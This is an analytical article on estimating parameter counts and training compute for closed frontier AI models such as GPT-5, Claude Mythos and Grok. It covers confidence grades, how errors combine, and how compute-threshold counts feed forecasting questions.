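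The estimates for GPT-5 conflict. Nesov put it at no more than 0.9 trillion parameters, while Nvidia's slides and Li's test both point to about 2 trillion. Li's test uses only the model's answers, so its agreement with the slides is some evidence for the larger size. If Li's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-5 has 0.9 trillion parameters or fewer is about one in seven. The larger size is therefore more likely, though Nikolić's method gave much lower figures than Li's for OpenAI's models generally. For GPT-5.5, Nesov and Li roughly agree.

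The agreement on about 10 trillion parameters for Mythos is weak evidence because the estimates may not be independent. The rumour was already circulating when Nesov chose the same number, and the people behind the Financial Times figure could have read either. Li's separate evidence suggests a model about a third as large, and Li's interval implies about a one in fifteen chance of 10 trillion or more. However, frequent refusals would make Li's estimate too low, and Fable 5 is the version with the stricter safeguards.

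There are fewer estimates of training compute:

| Version | Evidence | Date | Label | FLOP | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Epoch AI's table of models | 2026 | Inferred | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ – 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-5.5 | Nesov, power and chips | 2026 | Inferred | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | none given |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's chip count, for an assumed three months | September 2026 | Inferred from a stated input | 8 × 10²⁶ | up to 1.6 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit |
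| Claude Mythos | Nesov, power and chips | 2026 | Inferred | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | none given |
| Claude Mythos | Greenblatt, Amazon's site | 2026 | Inferred | 5 × 10²⁶ | none given |

The two Mythos figures differ by a factor of 2.6, but both assume a three-month run on part of the hardware Anthropic could have used. If the run lasted six weeks, both would be wrong. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 fits its own earlier conclusion that the model took less compute than GPT-4.5, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for any Opus model from 4 to 4.8.

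### Checking estimates against later disclosures

When a developer publishes the weights of a model it had kept closed, others can score outsiders' estimates of it. xAI did this with Grok 2, its top model of 2024, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, by kimjohn, counts 269.5 billion parameters in the published files, 115.0 billion of them active.

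No well-documented estimate of Grok 2's size from before the release appears to exist, so the count can't test the methods used on closed models. It can test some shortcuts, because several people guessed the size soon after the release in the forum thread *What do we know about the architecture so far?*:

| Guess | Basis | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 billion total | 500 gigabytes of files, two bytes per parameter | 7% too low |
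| 314 billion total | Assumed the same design as Grok-1 | 17% too high |
| 260 billion total | Rough calculation | 4% too low |
| 30 billion active | The same rough calculation | 74% too low |

Grok 2's total parameter count was easy to guess from the size of its publicly available files, but its active count was harder. The model uses two of its eight experts for each token, which suggests that a quarter of its parameters, or about 67 billion, are active. The real share is 43%, because every token also passes through layers outside the experts. The six unused experts account for the 154.5 billion difference between total and active parameters, so each expert has about 25.7 billion and the shared layers have 63.5 billion. An outsider who applied the usual active share of one in eight, or one in 20, to the correct total would have underestimated the active count by a factor of 3.4 or 8.5.

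Some developers have given sizes for models whose weights remain closed, and these allow a better test of Li's method, since Li did not use the models for calibration:

| Model | Known size (trillions) | Li's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 30% too low |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 33% too low |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 38% too high |
| Qwen3-Max | about 1 | 0.61 | 39% too low |

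The Grok sizes come from Musk, and the Qwen3-Max size comes from Epoch AI's description of Alibaba's model. All four estimates are within a factor of 1.7 of the stated sizes, well inside Li's interval. Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base, so they count as one test, but it's reassuring that the method gave them almost the same size.

When xAI released Grok 2's weights, Musk promised to release Grok 3's in about six months. Li still listed Grok 3 as proprietary in mid-2026. Its release would give Li a larger model than any in the current calibration and let outsiders check Musk's own figure. They still couldn't determine its training compute from the weights, which don't record how many tokens a model was trained on.

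### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how far they could be wrong. Each grade stands for a 90% interval:

| Grade | True value lies within | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times, either way | The developer reported the figures, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times | The number format or another important input is also unclear |
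| Speculative | about 31 times | Chips and training time are themselves estimates |

An entry can get the top grade without a utilisation figure, because utilisation for language models is typically 30–50%, a much narrower range than the factor of three either way that the grade allows. The developers of MedBERT, a small medical model, said they trained it on one V100 chip for a week but didn't say which number format they used. That omission keeps it from the top grade, because the format alone could change the compute by a factor of four.

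The grade covers parameters, training compute and dataset size together, and reflects the least certain of the values that Epoch AI has filled in. A good compute estimate can therefore have a poor grade if the dataset size is a guess.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimate for GPT-4 as Speculative because it had only secondhand reports about the hardware and training duration. Its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a wide interval, from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve of that width, the chance that GPT-4 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only 64%, although Epoch AI treats it as the first model to do so.

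Few people who follow the field would give such low odds, and the shape of the curve is part of the reason. The figure is probably within about 30% of the truth if the 2023 leak about GPT-4 was accurate, but it could be off by almost any amount if somebody invented the leak. A single bell curve describes neither case well, and the grade has to be wide enough to cover both.

### Combining errors

Most estimates multiply several uncertain inputs. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and independent errors add as squares, just as the sides of a right triangle give its longest side. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the factors by which the inputs could be off, and p₁, p₂ are the powers to which the formula raises them, the factor F for the result is

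log F = √((p₁ log f₁)² + (p₂ log f₂)² + …).

To convert Li's estimate of Claude Fable 5's total parameters into training compute, for example, an outsider needs the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens per active parameter. Compute is 6 × tokens per active parameter × (active parameters)², so a factor-of-two error in either the total or the active share changes the compute estimate by a factor of four.

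| Input | Middle value | 90% range | Factor | Power | Power × log₁₀ of factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion | 3.2 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Active share | 1 in 15.5 | 1 in 30 to 1 in 8 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Tokens per active parameter | 395 | 120–1,300 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.52 |

The last two ranges run between values seen or assumed for other models, and treating them as 90% ranges is a judgement. The middle values give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The three contributions combine to 1.27 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 19 in each direction, so the interval runs from about 6 × 10²⁴ to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

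Multiplying the three worst cases together would have given a factor of about 126, which is far too pessimistic because it assumes all three inputs are at their limits in the same direction. Even the narrower calculated range is too wide to choose between Nesov's and Greenblatt's figures for Mythos, which both fall inside it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the total size, but even if Anthropic published the exact total, the other two inputs would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of about six.

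The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated. Models with a smaller active share tend to train on more tokens per active parameter, and those two differences partly cancel, so the true interval may be a little narrower. The true interval is wider when inputs share a source. For example, if the chip count and the duration both came from one false leak, they may both be wrong in the same direction.

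### From single estimates to counts

Regulators and forecasters often care more about how many models have passed a compute threshold than about any one model. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers had announced over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and about two appeared each month during 2024. The first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025.

Such counts usually compare each model's central figure with the threshold and ignore the grade. Epoch AI's table has compute figures for four closed models from 2025. Treating each grade as a bell curve gives these chances of being above 10²⁶ FLOP:

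| Model | Epoch AI's figure | Grade | Chance above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 21% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 18% |

Comparing each model's central estimate with the threshold gives a count of one model above it, while adding up the models' chances of being above it gives 1.6. The gap between the two methods grows when many models are just below the threshold, as they are whenever the threshold is near the frontier. Other evidence can improve both counts. For example, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, which reduces that model's chance of being above the threshold to nearly zero.

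Epoch AI has also forecast the counts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run of each year from investment, chip performance per dollar and training duration. It then spreads the year's other models below that run in the pattern of 2010–2024 and counts those above the threshold. For 10²⁶ FLOP it gives:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models by 2027 | Models by 2030 |
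|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. If GPT-5.1 uses GPT-4o's pretrained base, as Nesov thinks, it wouldn't add to the count either. The count would be higher under a law that treats each released version as a separate model.

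A chart of the largest model to date depends even more on individual estimates. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's figures by month and warns that the estimates for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain. An overestimate that sets the maximum stays there until a higher estimate replaces it or someone revises the data. Because the chart selects the highest figure, it also tends to select models whose compute Epoch AI has overestimated.

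Estimates of compute also affect forecasts of capability. Claude Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Forecasting AI Futures considered why the gain came so quickly. If Anthropic had simply used far more compute than its trend implied, later models might return to the old pace. The article could not determine whether Greenblatt's first guess of 10²⁷ FLOP was above trend for Anthropic.

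Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos implies a thirtyfold increase in under 14 months, whereas growth of fivefold a year would give about sixfold. Greenblatt's revised figure for Mythos still implies a fifteenfold increase. However, Sonnet was a mid-sized model and Mythos was Anthropic's largest, so much of the increase may only be the difference between model tiers.

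### Questions that wait for a number

Prediction platforms have to decide what happens when a developer says nothing. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will publish a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and it has unusually complete rules:

- A statement by the developer overrides any outside estimate.
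- If the developer gives no figure, the organisers wait for Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its grade.
- If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, they consult experts or other research organisations.
- If new information shows that a model from before September 2025 had already reached 10²⁷, they void the question.

Ignoring the grade makes the question easy to settle, but it lets small differences between estimates decide the outcome. A Speculative entry of 1.1 × 10²⁷ would resolve the question "yes", even though the chance that the model passed the threshold would be only about 52%. An entry of 9 × 10²⁶ would put the chance at 48% and leave the question open. GPT-6 Astra could easily be such a case, because the answer might depend on whether an Epoch AI analyst assumes 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

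The rules also have a gap, because they cover what happens if Epoch AI stops making estimates but not what happens if it continues and leaves the largest models blank. In that case the organisers would have to keep waiting. A forecaster therefore has to judge both whether anyone will train such a model and whether anyone will publish a number for it. A low probability may reflect doubt only about publication.

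Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022), a question about training runs, includes the word "estimated", so it is literally about what somebody will publish. Metaculus has displayed a value of 5 × 10²⁶ for it, the same as Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. An older question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), closed to forecasts in March 2025 and is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2030. A petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days.

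Forecasting questions that rely on a government for the answer can fail as well. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, stood at 90% among 32 forecasters. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report runs of this size that day. The forecasters may have been right about the training run, but they received no score.

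### What missing models do to the trend

Epoch AI's database grew from over 3,000 models in September 2025 to over 3,700 by late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The new entries don't necessarily include compute figures, and those figures are missing for the models where they matter most.

Epoch AI published a table that includes models released up to June 2026 alongside an analysis of how long GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index. The table has no compute figure for at least 17 closed models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. It lists 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, two open models from the same year.

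A plot of only the filled-in rows would show the largest training compute falling by a factor of about 50, from Grok 4 in 2025 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. It would also show no 2026 model above 10²⁶ FLOP, although Epoch AI's median scenario expected about 30 in total for that period. Neither result is evidence of how much compute developers used. Other versions of Epoch AI's data may contain estimates that this table lacks, but any version with blank compute fields would have the same problem.

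The confidence grades don't show whether a model has a compute estimate. Epoch AI's table labels Claude Fable 5 "Confident" and GPT-5.5 "Likely", although both compute fields are empty. Someone who filtered the table for reliable entries would keep Fable 5 and might not notice that its compute estimate is missing.

Epoch AI considered models without compute estimates in its 2025 forecast. In 2023 there were 70 notable base models, and 44 of them had compute estimates. Extending both trends to 2030 gave 155 and 140 models, which differ much less than the forecast's scenarios do. This is a fair argument that the missing models matter little to the total, but it doesn't hold for counts near the frontier if the missing models are mostly the largest ones, as they probably are. An earlier Epoch AI survey found that almost half of large models had downloadable weights, but most of these used between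 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the biggest closed models.

An analyst can avoid this mistake without a precise figure. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run, so Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5. Even the low estimate for GPT-4.5, based on chips and training duration, is above 10²⁶ FLOP. The analyst can therefore count Astra among the models above 10²⁶ FLOP and leave its compute field empty. For the other closed models, giving a wide range is more informative than leaving them out.

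### Keeping an estimate usable

Careful forecasters keep the original sentence, with its speaker, date and link, so that others can check whether it contained a qualifier such as "I speculate". They label each input as stated or assumed so that they know which to replace when new information arrives. For Astra, the chip count is stated and the three-month duration is assumed. They give a range and say what it covers, since the range for Musk's ratio is narrow only if it excludes the possibility that he was guessing. Before they know the answer, they write down what would change the estimate.

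For Claude Fable 5, such a note might read:

> Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, has an estimated 3.5 trillion total parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.1–11.2 trillion. Li inferred this from the model's score of 80.5% on 1,311 factual questions, using 93 open models [link to the version of the paper used]. The estimate should be higher if Fable 5 declined many of the hard questions. The interval should be wider if xAI releases Grok 3 and its size is far from 2.1 trillion. If Anthropic states the size of Fable 5, that figure should replace the estimate.
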